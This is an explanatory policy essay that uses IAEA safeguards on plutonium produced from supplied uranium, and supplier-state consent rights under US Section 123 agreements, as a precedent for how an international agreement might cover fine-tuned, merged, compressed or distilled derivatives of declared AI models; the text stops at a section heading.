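# Nuclear safeguards on derived material and supplier consent rights as a precedent for AI model derivatives

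## What is being compared: nuclear material and AI models

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not put nuclear material to forbidden uses. The agency inspects both the uranium a state buys and the plutonium that forms when that uranium goes through a reactor. The state that sold the uranium often keeps a right to approve what is done with it later, such as extracting the plutonium or transferring it to a third country. An international agreement on artificial intelligence might similarly extend obligations on a model to other models made from it, though no such agreement is in force.

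Suppose states had agreed to declare every AI model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. One state declares a model, and its army then secretly trains a copy a little further on military data until it is good at sorting intercepted messages for targets. The extra training falls far below the threshold for declaration. Such a rule would have to settle whether the declaration of the first model also binds the copy.

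Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* for governing AI through the chips and computation it needs, but they concede this gap. They write that small-scale uses of computation that could pose major risks, such as specialised AI for military use, probably call for some other approach.

Further training of a copied model can take far less computation than training the original. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to notify the government of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per adjustable number in the model for each token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A hypothetical model with 10^12 such numbers, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, would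 take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the threshold. Training a copy on another billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations, or one part in 20,000 of the original run. A rule could add the two runs together, but the copy would then exceed the threshold before any further training. Adding them also assumes that a model's past counts, which is the point in dispute.

### What passes from one model to the next

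A present-day AI model is a neural network, a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. The developer's program runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file, along with a description of the network and enough hardware to run it, has the model.

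Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators like it because it is easy to measure and because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, it is among the most reliable indicators of what a model might be able to do. The same researchers also call it a high-level proxy that does not give a full assessment.

Here, "declared weights" are those a state has reported under the hypothetical agreement. A "derivative model" is one made from another model, and its "descent" is the chain of models it came from. The four main ways of making a derivative transfer different things from the original model.

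Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and continues the training on new, usually narrower, data. The new model keeps the old weights, most of them only slightly changed, and most of the old behaviour. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training, which is why the army in the example would choose it. In a popular variant, the developer freezes the old weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The file of additional weights may be less than one percent of the size of the whole model, and it is useless without the original.

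Merging combines two or more sets of weights by arithmetic. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average of the corresponding old ones, *w* = *a* × *w*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *w*₂, where *a* is the first parent's share. This tends to work only when the parents have the same architecture and a common ancestor, for instance two fine-tuned versions of one base model. The merged model's parameters derive from every parent. Merging involves no training run, so it adds nothing to the compute counted toward a training threshold.

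Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The developer can store each weight in fewer bits (going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size) or delete the weights that contribute least, which is called pruning. The compressed copy again keeps the original's parameters, though they are less precise or fewer in number, and if the compression is done well, it also keeps nearly all of the original's behaviour. Companies routinely compress models to save money, so a compressed copy is not a sign that anyone is hiding something.

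Unlike the other methods, distillation need not transfer any parameters. The developer puts a large number of questions to the old model, the "teacher", and trains another model, the "student", to give the same answers. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also read the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Training then pushes the student's probabilities *q* towards the teacher's *p*, usually by minimising the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*), and each example carries much more information than a single chosen word would. A customer who sees only the teacher's text through a paid service can still distil the model, but less efficiently. Either way, the student learns the teacher's behaviour and can have a quite different architecture.

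Distillation also has no clear minimum. A developer might use an old model to write a few percent of a new model's training text, or to filter out bad pages. The old model then affects the new one only through the training data, and may pass on no recognisable behaviour. A rule about derivatives would have to draw a line somewhere between these cases and a student model that imitates its teacher on everything.

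### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). The two isotopes behave alike chemically, but slow neutrons readily split only uranium-235, and most power reactors need a higher concentration of it than natural uranium contains. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes the material's path from the mine onwards.

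Mills extract uranium from the ore as an impure oxide powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant purifies it and turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas with a little heating. An enrichment plant spins the gas in thousands of centrifuges to produce a stream with a higher share of uranium-235, typically 3 to 5 percent for a power reactor. A fuel plant then converts the enriched gas to uranium oxide, presses the oxide into pellets, bakes them, packs them into metal tubes, and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. Some reactors, notably the Canadian CANDU type, run on natural uranium, so their fuel is not enriched.

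A uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium even when its operator wants only electricity. When uranium-235 splits, it gives off heat and neutrons, and some of those neutrons hit the uranium-238 that makes up most of the fuel. A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron undergoes two radioactive decays and becomes plutonium-239. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so practically all of it is produced material, the term for fissionable material that comes from the use of other nuclear material or of a reactor.

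The used fuel is intensely radioactive and usually cools for about five years before anyone moves it. The owner can then store it or send it for reprocessing. At the reprocessing plant, remote-controlled machinery chops up the fuel assemblies, dissolves them, and chemically separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste. The plutonium leaves the plant as an oxide powder, sometimes mixed with uranium for use as new fuel.

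The IAEA compares materials using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 in it | 3–12 months |
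| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Separated plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |

These are planning figures. The times assume that the necessary plants already exist and work, and Rosenthal and colleagues say it is generally accepted that a weapon can be made with less than one significant quantity. The ordering matters here because it explains why the plutonium produced can be of more concern than the uranium supplied. Low-enriched fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while plutonium needs only chemical separation from the used fuel, which is hard and dangerous but does not require thousands of centrifuges.

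A large light-water reactor, the most common type, replaces about 30 tonnes of fuel a year. The spent fuel contains 200 to 300 kg of plutonium, or 25 to 37 significant quantities. When fresh, the same fuel was enriched to 3 to 5 percent and amounted to 12 to 20 significant quantities. An inspector who tracked only the supplied uranium would therefore miss the plutonium, which amounts to more significant quantities and is more readily usable.

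States have taken this route to weapons without enriching uranium. The graphite reactors of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, made the plutonium for the Trinity test and for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. North Korea later used a graphite reactor fuelled with natural uranium to make plutonium for its weapons.

Sastry and colleagues compare computing to uranium, but their analogy covers only the first part of this chain. They liken training to enrichment, chips to centrifuges, and the finished model to enriched uranium, and they mention plutonium only in a footnote. The question about derivative models concerns the next step, in which someone uses an existing model, like existing fuel, to make something else.

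The different ways one AI model can derive from another have counterparts in the nuclear chain. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights, much as a reactor transforms atoms of supplied uranium into plutonium. Distillation is closer to a buyer putting its own uranium into a supplied reactor, where nothing of the reactor ends up in the plutonium. The parallel is loose, since weights are information that anyone can copy without using up the original. Sastry and colleagues themselves see no obvious nuclear equivalent to the public release of a model's weights, which spares the recipient the cost of training.

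### Inspection and veto

Two separate controls follow nuclear material through this chain, and it is easy to run them together.

The first is inspection by the IAEA, whose founding Statute came into force in 1957. The Statute authorises the agency to run safeguards, but a state's detailed duties come from its own agreement with the agency. Most states have one because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, which can report it to the UN Security Council.

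The second control belongs to the state that supplied the uranium, reactor or technology. Its bilateral agreement with the buyer may give it consent rights, meaning the right to approve or refuse later acts such as reprocessing or retransfer (passing the goods, or something produced from them, to a third party). In the United States, Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires such an agreement before any significant civil nuclear export. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer from the research service of the US Congress, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or abandons its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can halt further exports. It must also have the right to demand back what it supplied and any plutonium produced from it.

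A non-nuclear-weapon state that runs its reactors on American fuel may want to reprocess the spent fuel. The NPT does not forbid this, and the IAEA does not decide whether to allow it. The IAEA inspects the reprocessing plant and accounts for the plutonium it produces. The United States, however, can refuse consent. If it consents, the inspections continue as before, because US consent does not change the state's obligations to the IAEA.

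An AI agreement could adopt either control without the other. With inspection alone, an international body would be entitled to know about the army's copy and examine it, but could object only if the agreement prohibited the use. A consent right would let a supplier refuse the use in advance. The opening example has no supplier, because the state trained the declared model itself. A veto like the one in nuclear agreements would apply only if the state had received the weights from another country under an agreement that reserved that right.

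## How IAEA safeguards follow material produced from safeguarded material

The IAEA's first inspection rules followed supplied uranium through one step only, covering just the "first generation" of material produced from it. The agency's Board of Governors approved the rules on 31 January 1961, and the IAEA published them as *The Agency's Safeguards* (INFCIRC/26, 1961). They applied to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, the material those reactors used and produced, and small research facilities.

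Suppose the agency supplied uranium to a state under these rules, and the state ran it through a reactor and separated the plutonium. Inspectors could account for this first generation of plutonium. The state might then mix it with its own uranium and load the mixture into a reactor it had built itself. As the plutonium atoms split, some of their neutrons would turn the state's uranium-238 into new plutonium. This second generation fell outside the 1961 rules, and it could be large because a breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it burns.

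Only part of the reason for dropping the first-generation limit is public. The Board had written INFCIRC/26 for the needs it expected in the immediate future and provided for a general review after two years. On 26 February 1964, as Rockwood recounts in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013), the Board extended the rules to larger reactors. The same day, it appointed a working group to review the whole system, and the group's report had restricted circulation. A year later the Board provisionally approved a revised text, which went to the agency's General Conference as the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965). The revised text dropped the limit without explanation.

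The revised text has a legal basis for going further. Under paragraph 16, it is "desirable", in the light of Article XII.A.5 of the agency's Statute, that agreements continue safeguards on produced special fissionable material. (Special fissionable material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are "source material".) Article XII.A.5 lets the agency require that plutonium recovered from spent fuel stay in peaceful use under continuing safeguards, and that the state deposit any excess with the agency. The article does not limit these powers to one generation of material. The 1961 limit was probably a stopgap for an inspectorate with a few small reactors to watch, and the review probably extended the rules to what the Statute already allowed. This is an inference from the sequence of documents, and the working group may have had other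 reasons.

The Board gave its final approval in September 1965. It added an annex on reprocessing plants in 1966 and another on fuel conversion and fabrication plants in 1968. The complete text is the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66/Rev.2.

### Coverage through a facility or through material

The procedures in INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 bind a state only once its own agreement with the IAEA incorporates them. Such agreements are called item-specific because they cover named materials and facilities, and what comes from them, rather than the state's whole nuclear programme.

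Israel, which has never joined the NPT, shows how narrow such coverage can be. The IAEA secretariat's study *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) lists two Israeli research reactors. Safeguards applied to the 5-megawatt reactor and to some heavy water from the United States, but not to the 26-megawatt reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre, which runs on natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to making plutonium.

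Each agreement uses an inventory to track what it covers. When the state receives a covered item, usually an import, it notifies the agency, which adds the item to the inventory. The main part of the inventory also includes any nuclear material the state produces, processes or uses with the listed items. A subsidiary part lists other facilities while they hold covered material, and an inactive part lists material that is temporarily or conditionally free of inspection. As Rockwood notes, the inventory can even include facilities the state copied from a supplied plant or built with supplied technology.

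Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 determines which nuclear material belongs on the list. Some is listed because a supplier or the state placed it under safeguards directly, and some because of where it has been or what it came from.

Paragraph 19(d) applies safeguards to material that "is being or has been" produced, processed or used in a safeguarded facility. If a state loads its own uranium into a safeguarded reactor, both the uranium and the plutonium that forms in it come under safeguards. Because the paragraph includes material that "has been" in the facility, moving the fuel out does not end coverage. The paragraph applies to reactors and to plants for reprocessing, enrichment, conversion or fuel fabrication, but not to mines or ore mills.

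Paragraph 19(e) bases coverage on the material. If a state loads supplied fuel into a reactor it built itself, plutonium "produced in or by the use of" that fuel is under safeguards, although the reactor is not. The words "or by the use of" extend the rule to plutonium made outside the fuel rods. An operator can surround a reactor core with a blanket of other uranium, which absorbs neutrons from the core and partly turns into plutonium. That plutonium is covered because the supplied fuel was used to produce it, even though it contains none of that fuel's atoms.

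Paragraph 19(e) also applies to its own results, which is how the 1965 revision extended safeguards beyond the first generation of produced material without listing later generations. Plutonium that comes under safeguards through 19(e) counts as safeguarded nuclear material, so any plutonium a state produces by using it is also safeguarded, as is each generation after that. A rule for AI models could work the same way. If a model made from a covered model is itself covered, a fine-tuned copy of a fine-tuned copy needs no separate provision.

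### Small amounts and mixed reactors

If the rule had no exemptions, the inventory would soon fill with trivial quantities. Paragraph 21 lets a state request an exemption, which the agency must grant as long as the total exempt material in that state stays within these limits: 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Partly enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight, so 80 kilograms enriched to 5 percent uses up the whole 1-kilogram allowance.

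The 1-kilogram ceiling for plutonium is one eighth of a significant quantity, while the 10-tonne ceiling for natural uranium is a full significant quantity.

Paragraph 22 exempts plutonium produced in the fuel of a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. At that rate, producing 8 kg would take 80 years. The paragraph also exempts material produced in reactors with less than 3 megawatts of thermal power, provided such reactors total no more than 6 megawatts in one state.

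The harder case is a reactor that burns safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel together. The plutonium atoms it produces are identical, so nobody can tell which fuel's neutrons made which atoms. Paragraph 23 bases the safeguarded share on *r*, the ratio of fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel to all the fissionable isotopes in the reactor. If *r* is below 0.3, a fraction *r* of the produced material comes under safeguards. If *r* is 0.3 or more, all of it does. The ratio must be recalculated whenever the operator changes the fuel loading.

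Suppose a reactor's fuel contains 1,000 kg of fissionable isotopes and the reactor makes 250 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the output of a large power reactor. If 200 kg of those isotopes are in safeguarded fuel, *r* is 0.2 and safeguards apply to 50 kg of the plutonium. If 290 kg are in safeguarded fuel, safeguards apply to 72.5 kg, but at 300 kg they apply to all 250 kg. An operator at 290 kg who replaces 10 kg of the state's own fissionable isotopes with supplied ones therefore brings another 177.5 kg of plutonium under safeguards.

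The rule errs in the supplier's favour above the threshold, which gives the state a reason to stay just below it. INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 does not derive the figure 0.3, and a different number would have served the same purpose. Having a cut-off saves work, because once the safeguarded share is substantial, inspectors can treat the whole output alike instead of working out the split with the state after every reloading.

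The proportional rule, however, applies only to produced material that is under safeguards solely because of paragraph 19(e). If the reactor itself is under safeguards, paragraph 19(d) covers all the plutonium produced there, no matter how little of the fuel came from abroad.

The 1961 rules, INFCIRC/26, used a different test for mixed reactors. All the special fissionable material from an unsafeguarded reactor came under safeguards if the safeguarded fuel allowed the reactor to run at more than twice the power it could reach without that fuel. Applying this test meant estimating how the reactor would have performed with a different load. In 1965 the Board replaced it with a count of what was in the reactor, which inspectors can check against fuel records.

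### Blending

Fuel plants also mix uranium of different origins and enrichments, and a state could try to hide supplied uranium in a much larger quantity of its own. The annex that the Board added in 1968 therefore requires the state to tell the agency about the blending programme early enough for inspectors to check that it goes as planned. Paragraph 11 of the annex sets how much of the blend stays under safeguards.

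The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded uranium supplies at least 30% of the blend's fissionable isotopes and the mixing raises the concentration of fissionable isotopes in the unsafeguarded material the state added.

If a state mixes 100 kg of safeguarded uranium at 5 percent enrichment (5 kg of uranium-235) with 900 kg of its own unsafeguarded uranium at 0.7 percent (6.3 kg), the safeguarded share of the fissionable isotopes is 5 / 11.3, or about 0.44. The blend is enriched to 1.13 percent, so the mixing has improved the state's own uranium. Both conditions hold, so all 1,000 kg stays under safeguards.

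If the state adds 3,000 kg instead, its own uranium brings in 21 kg of uranium-235, and the safeguarded share falls to 5 / 26, or about 0.19. The annex then requires a calculation in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium, the conversion depends on the enrichment *e*, written as a fraction:

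- at 1 percent or more, multiply the weight in kilograms by *e*²;
- between 0.5 and 1 percent, multiply it by 0.0001;
- at 0.5 percent or less, multiply it by 0.00005.

The original 100 kg at 5 percent amounts to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms. The portion of the blend that stays under safeguards must contain at least 0.25 effective kilograms too. The blend weighs 3,100 kg and contains 26 kg of uranium-235, so its enrichment is 0.84 percent and each kilogram counts as 0.0001 effective kilograms. At least 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500 kg must therefore stay under safeguards, and the state may withdraw the other 600 kg from inspection.

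If the whole blend contains fewer effective kilograms than the original uranium did, the whole blend stays under safeguards. The covered portion must also contain at least as many fissionable atoms as the original uranium. In this example, 2,500 kg of the blend contains about 21 kg of uranium-235, more than the 5 kg in the original uranium.

Under a simple count of uranium-235 atoms, the state could have released far more of the blend. About 596 kg of it contains 5 kg of uranium-235, so the state could have kept only that amount under inspection and released some 2,500 kg. The effective kilogram reverses those proportions because it squares the enrichment. Diluting enriched uranium reduces the effective kilograms in each kilogram faster than it reduces the uranium-235, so it takes more diluted uranium to make up the same number of effective kilograms.

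The table adds two cases worked out under the same rules, leaving aside processing losses.

| Safeguarded uranium | Unsafeguarded uranium added | Safeguarded share of fissionable isotopes | Enrichment of blend | Stays under safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg at 5% | 900 kg at 0.7% | 0.44 | 1.13% | all 1,000 kg |
| 100 kg at 5% | 3,000 kg at 0.7% | 0.19 | 0.84% | 2,500 of 3,100 kg |
| 100 kg at 5% | 30,000 kg at 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.71% | 2,500 of 30,100 kg |
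| 100 kg at 3% | 100 kg at 5% | 0.38 | 4% | 75 of 200 kg |

Adding 30,000 kg of uranium reduces the safeguarded share to about a fortieth, but the covered amount is still 2,500 kg. The multiplier stays at 0.0001 down to 0.5 percent enrichment, so a state cannot remove the obligation by adding more natural uranium. In the last row, the safeguarded share exceeds 0.3, but the safeguarded uranium is less enriched than the other uranium and has not improved it. Only a portion therefore stays under safeguards. Its size depends on the number of uranium-235 atoms, so 3 kg of uranium-235 at 4 percent enrichment corresponds to 75 kg of uranium.

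The annex treats plutonium mixed with plutonium in a similar way, multiplying its weight by the square of its fissionable fraction. A mixture of uranium and plutonium stays entirely under safeguards until someone separates the two. Safeguards then cover only the component that was originally safeguarded.

In all these cases the obligation attaches to an amount, because an inspector cannot tell which 2,500 kg of a uniform powder came from the supplied 100 kg. The annex on reprocessing plants follows the same principle. If a plant outside safeguards has to process safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel together, the agency may inspect the whole batch while it is in the machinery. Afterwards the state and the agency choose which part of the output will remain under safeguards. The nuclear rules do not settle whether any such measure could exist for a model, whose weights have no quantity to divide.

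### How coverage ends

INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 extends safeguards from one generation of nuclear material to the next, but it also contains many ways for material to leave safeguards, most of which are listed in paragraph 26.

When a state returns supplied material to the country it came from, safeguards on the material end if they applied only because of that supply and the state has not "improved" the material. Improvement includes increasing the amount of fissionable isotopes that can be separated chemically. Used fuel counts as improved because it now contains plutonium, so returning it ends safeguards only if someone has separated out the plutonium or safeguards on the plutonium have ended for another reason.

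Safeguards can also end on a state's own uranium that came under them through use in a safeguarded reactor. The agency must determine that the uranium was under safeguards only because of that use, that it has left the reactor, and that the plutonium produced in it has gone elsewhere or is no longer under safeguards. The separated plutonium can stay on the safeguards inventory after the uranium comes off it.

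Safeguards also end when the agency determines that material has been consumed, as when uranium-235 fissions, has become practically irrecoverable, or is too dilute to use in any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. Blending enriched uranium down to the natural level would not meet the dilution test, because natural uranium is still usable as reactor fuel. A state that wants to use uranium for a non-nuclear purpose, such as making an alloy or a ceramic, can agree with the agency under paragraph 27 on the terms for ending safeguards.

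With the agency's agreement, a state can remove material from safeguards by substitution, which means placing an equivalent amount of the same element under safeguards instead. The replacement must contain at least as much of the fissionable isotopes by weight, in a similar or higher concentration, and must not already be under safeguards. (The agency may also accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 5 percent or less.) For example, a state could replace 50 kg of plutonium made from supplied fuel with 50 kg of equal quality that it had made with no outside help. Safeguards would then no longer cover the plutonium derived from the supplied fuel, even though the state still had it.

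The amount of material a state must keep under safeguards therefore depends on how much was produced from safeguarded material, but the state may substitute other material. The agency accepts this because one kilogram of plutonium is as useful as another of the same quality, and its concern is that the quantity outside inspection does not grow.

Under paragraphs 24 and 25, the agency may temporarily suspend safeguards on small amounts of material that a state sends away for processing or research. It may also suspend them on used fuel sent for reprocessing if the state places substitute material under safeguards in the meantime. Under one provision, uranium enriched to at least 90 percent may substitute for plutonium for up to six months.

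Exporting material does not by itself release it from safeguards. Under paragraph 28, safeguarded material may not leave a state until the agency has satisfied itself that one of four conditions holds: (1) the material is going back to its original supplier; (2) it is travelling under a suspension of the kind just described; (3) the agency has arranged to inspect it in the receiving country; or (4) the material did not come through an agency project, and the receiving country will apply other safeguards that the agency accepts as broadly equivalent. Material exported under the fourth condition comes under the agency's safeguards again if it returns. Any consent right a supplier state has applies separately.

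### The gap left by expiry

Paragraph 26(f), the last of the paragraph's grounds for ending safeguards, threatened to make the others meaningless. It ends safeguards when the conditions in the agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise", and agreements often ran for a fixed number of years. The 1961 rules had even required a fixed term where states voluntarily asked the agency to inspect: such an agreement was to be "made for a specified period".

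Paragraph 16 called continued safeguards on produced material desirable but left it to each agreement to provide for them. A state with a 20-year agreement covering a supplied reactor and its fuel might have hundreds of kilograms of separated plutonium on the agency's inventory when the agreement expired. Safeguards on that plutonium could then expire too, though no one had burned, returned or replaced it and plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

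The Board took up the problem in 1973 in GOV/1621. According to Rockwood, it was concerned about the need to safeguard produced material after an agreement had expired. Since 1974, the duration of item-specific agreements has therefore depended on the actual use of the supplied items in the receiving state, rather than being a fixed number of years. Safeguards must continue on every item, including later generations of produced material, until they end under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2.

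According to the IAEA's 1989 study, the Board's decision had two parts. First, an agreement should last for as long as the state uses the items. Second, the termination clause should keep the parties' rights and obligations in force for supplied nuclear material, and for special fissionable material connected with any supplied material, equipment or facility, until the agency has ended safeguards on that material under paragraph 26 or 27. A state that shuts down and dismantles a supplied reactor has stopped using it, but the plutonium from that reactor stays under safeguards.

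The study gives a more bureaucratic motive than Rockwood does, which is to make agreements more standardised. The two accounts are compatible, since produced material would also lose protection on different dates if agreements varied in length.

The Board left paragraph 26(f) in place and closed the gap by changing the terms of the agreements, so that 26(f) could no longer take effect on a calendar date while covered plutonium remained. The protection therefore depends on what each agreement contains. Neither account describes the Board rewriting agreements already in force, so a state with an older fixed-term agreement could presumably hold the agency to the original end date.

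### Coverage without ancestry

The NPT introduced a different system that makes most of this tracing unnecessary. In 1970 the Board set up a committee to work out the agreements, called comprehensive agreements, that the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states would have to sign. The resulting text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153, became the basis for negotiating them.

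These agreements implement the NPT promise of safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in the state's territory or under its control elsewhere. Plutonium comes under safeguards because it is in a peaceful programme, regardless of whether the uranium came from Canada or a domestic mine, whether the reactor was imported, or what share of the fuel was foreign. Because the state has no unsafeguarded peaceful stock for supplied material to mix with, INFCIRC/153 has no counterpart to the 0.3 ratio or the blending calculation.

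The rules use a starting point in the fuel cycle instead of ancestry. Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing. When a state imports or exports uranium or thorium that is past those stages but not yet subject to full safeguards, it generally has to report the quantity and composition, and for exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state also the destination. Full safeguards begin when material reaches a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a state imports material at that stage or beyond. Yellowcake usually falls before this point, and the purified product of a conversion plant falls after it.

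A comprehensive safeguards agreement offers fewer ways to remove material from safeguards than an item-specific agreement. Safeguards end when material has been consumed, diluted beyond nuclear usefulness or made practically irrecoverable, and the state can agree with the agency to release material for non-nuclear use. They also end in an exporting state when the receiving state takes responsibility for the material. The exemption ceilings of 1 kilogram, 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes are the same as in INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, with a few additional exemptions, such as for gram quantities inside instruments. The agreement does not provide for substitution, because any replacement from the state's peaceful programme would already be under safeguards. A separate provision allows a state to withdraw material for certain military uses, but not for explosives.

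Under comprehensive safeguards, inspectors don't need to trace what each material was derived from, but they do have to establish that the state has declared everything. An item-specific inventory only has to contain the listed items and whatever came from them, whereas a comprehensive declaration can be entirely accurate and still omit a secret reactor. After inspectors discovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, the Board affirmed in February 1992 that the agency must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved a model for additional protocols, which give inspectors more information and wider access, including environmental sampling away from declared sites.

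An AI agreement could be based on either item-specific or comprehensive safeguards. An item-specific agreement would cover named models and their descendants, so it would need a way to establish descent. A comprehensive agreement would cover all models that meet a definition, including secretly fine-tuned copies, regardless of which model they came from. It would need a definition that does not depend on ancestry and a way to find undeclared models.

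The origin of nuclear material still plays some role under comprehensive agreements. Supplier states track material subject to their conditions, because a supplier's right to refuse reprocessing depends on whether the plutonium came from its uranium or reactor. When a state with an older item-specific agreement brings a comprehensive one into force, the IAEA suspends the application of the older safeguards instead of cancelling them.

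### What "perpetuity" amounts to

The obligation on produced material is better described as indefinite than perpetual. It passes from one generation of material to the next with no limit on the number of generations, and under an item-specific agreement written since 1974 it has no end date. But a state can end the obligation within years by burning its plutonium, returning its supplies or offering a substitute, and the rules are plainly written in the expectation that states will do so.

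The state cannot normally end the safeguards obligation alone, however. The agency must determine that material has been consumed or is irrecoverable, agree to any substitution, and be satisfied before an export goes ahead. The post-1974 agreements are strong because the obligation lasts until the agency accepts that a recognised ground for ending it applies, and the passage of time is not such a ground.

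Comprehensive agreements cover more but can end more abruptly. Such an agreement generally stays in force while the state is party to the NPT or another treaty that required it, and Rockwood points out that it has no provision for safeguards on produced material to continue after it expires. The NPT allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. All the material under the agreement, including plutonium inspected for decades, could then fall outside it.

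The five nuclear-weapon states commit to even less. They let the agency inspect civil facilities under voluntary offers, but they can withdraw material and facilities from safeguards after notifying the agency.

INFCIRC/153 suspends earlier safeguards only while the comprehensive agreement "is in force". If that agreement lapsed in a state that also had an older item-specific one, the earlier safeguards should apply again to the listed items and to what came from them. Inspectors would then have to work out how much of the state's plutonium came from those items, after years in which the agency's own coverage had not depended on knowing this.

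## How supplier states keep consent over reprocessing and retransfer

Before 1978, US agreements generally required a buyer to get American consent before reprocessing spent fuel or sending it abroad. Buyers requested consent on a form called the MB-10. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019), a legal paper highly critical of later US practice, describes officials granting these requests almost automatically.

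Congress tightened the system in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which amended the Atomic Energy Act. Section 123 of the amended act lists what an agreement must contain. Section 127 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to check for similar protections before it licenses an export. Section 131 governs how the government answers when a buyer later asks to reprocess or retransfer the material.

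### The nine conditions

Section 123a requires an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state to include nine commitments. The list uses the American term "special nuclear material" for what the IAEA calls "special fissionable material."

1. Safeguards continue on the supplied material and equipment, and on special nuclear material produced with them.
2. The buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.
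3. The buyer uses nothing supplied, and nothing produced with it, for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of what it supplied, and of special nuclear material produced with it, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The buyer does not retransfer supplied items, or special nuclear material produced with them, without US consent.
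6. The buyer protects the material against theft and sabotage.
7. The buyer does not enrich or reprocess supplied material, or material produced with supplied material or facilities, without prior US approval.
8. The United States approves in advance where the buyer stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to whatever the buyer makes or builds using sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

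Kerr and Nikitin summarise the first condition as safeguards "in perpetuity", and so does *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Both paraphrase the statute, which requires safeguards "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of the buyer, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement".

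Suppose an agreement expires in 2040 while the buyer still holds 100 kg of plutonium from American fuel. The safeguards commitment continues for as long as the buyer has the plutonium. It ends if the buyer burns the plutonium in a reactor or, with American consent, ships it to another country, where that country's own commitments apply. "In perpetuity" therefore means that the commitment has no fixed end date. The same wording would be stricter for AI weights, because a state that sends a copy abroad still has the original and would remain bound.

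The statute applies this wording only to safeguards. The conditions on retransfer and reprocessing do not specify a duration, so whether the US veto continues after an agreement expires depends on the agreement's text. US agreements commonly include a clause that preserves these rights for as long as the buyer has covered material.

The statutory right of return has narrow triggers, and a state that breaks its safeguards agreement without abandoning it does not meet them. However, Section 129 requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a state that materially violates its agreement, unless the President waives the requirement.

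The supplier state must consent to each retransfer of the material. A Japanese utility that sends American-supplied spent fuel to Britain needs American consent for the shipment. If the British plant separates the plutonium, returning that plutonium to Japan also requires American consent.

The condition on enrichment and reprocessing has the widest reach. A buyer that puts its own uranium into an American-supplied reactor needs American approval before it reprocesses the used fuel, even though the United States never owned the uranium. But the condition does not apply if the buyer enriches its own uranium in a plant it built without American help.

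Section 127 repeats much of this at the export stage. The Commission must find, among other things, that the buyer will not reprocess or retransfer the exported material, or special nuclear material produced from it, without US approval. If the Commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order after giving Congress 60 days to object.

### One request under Section 131

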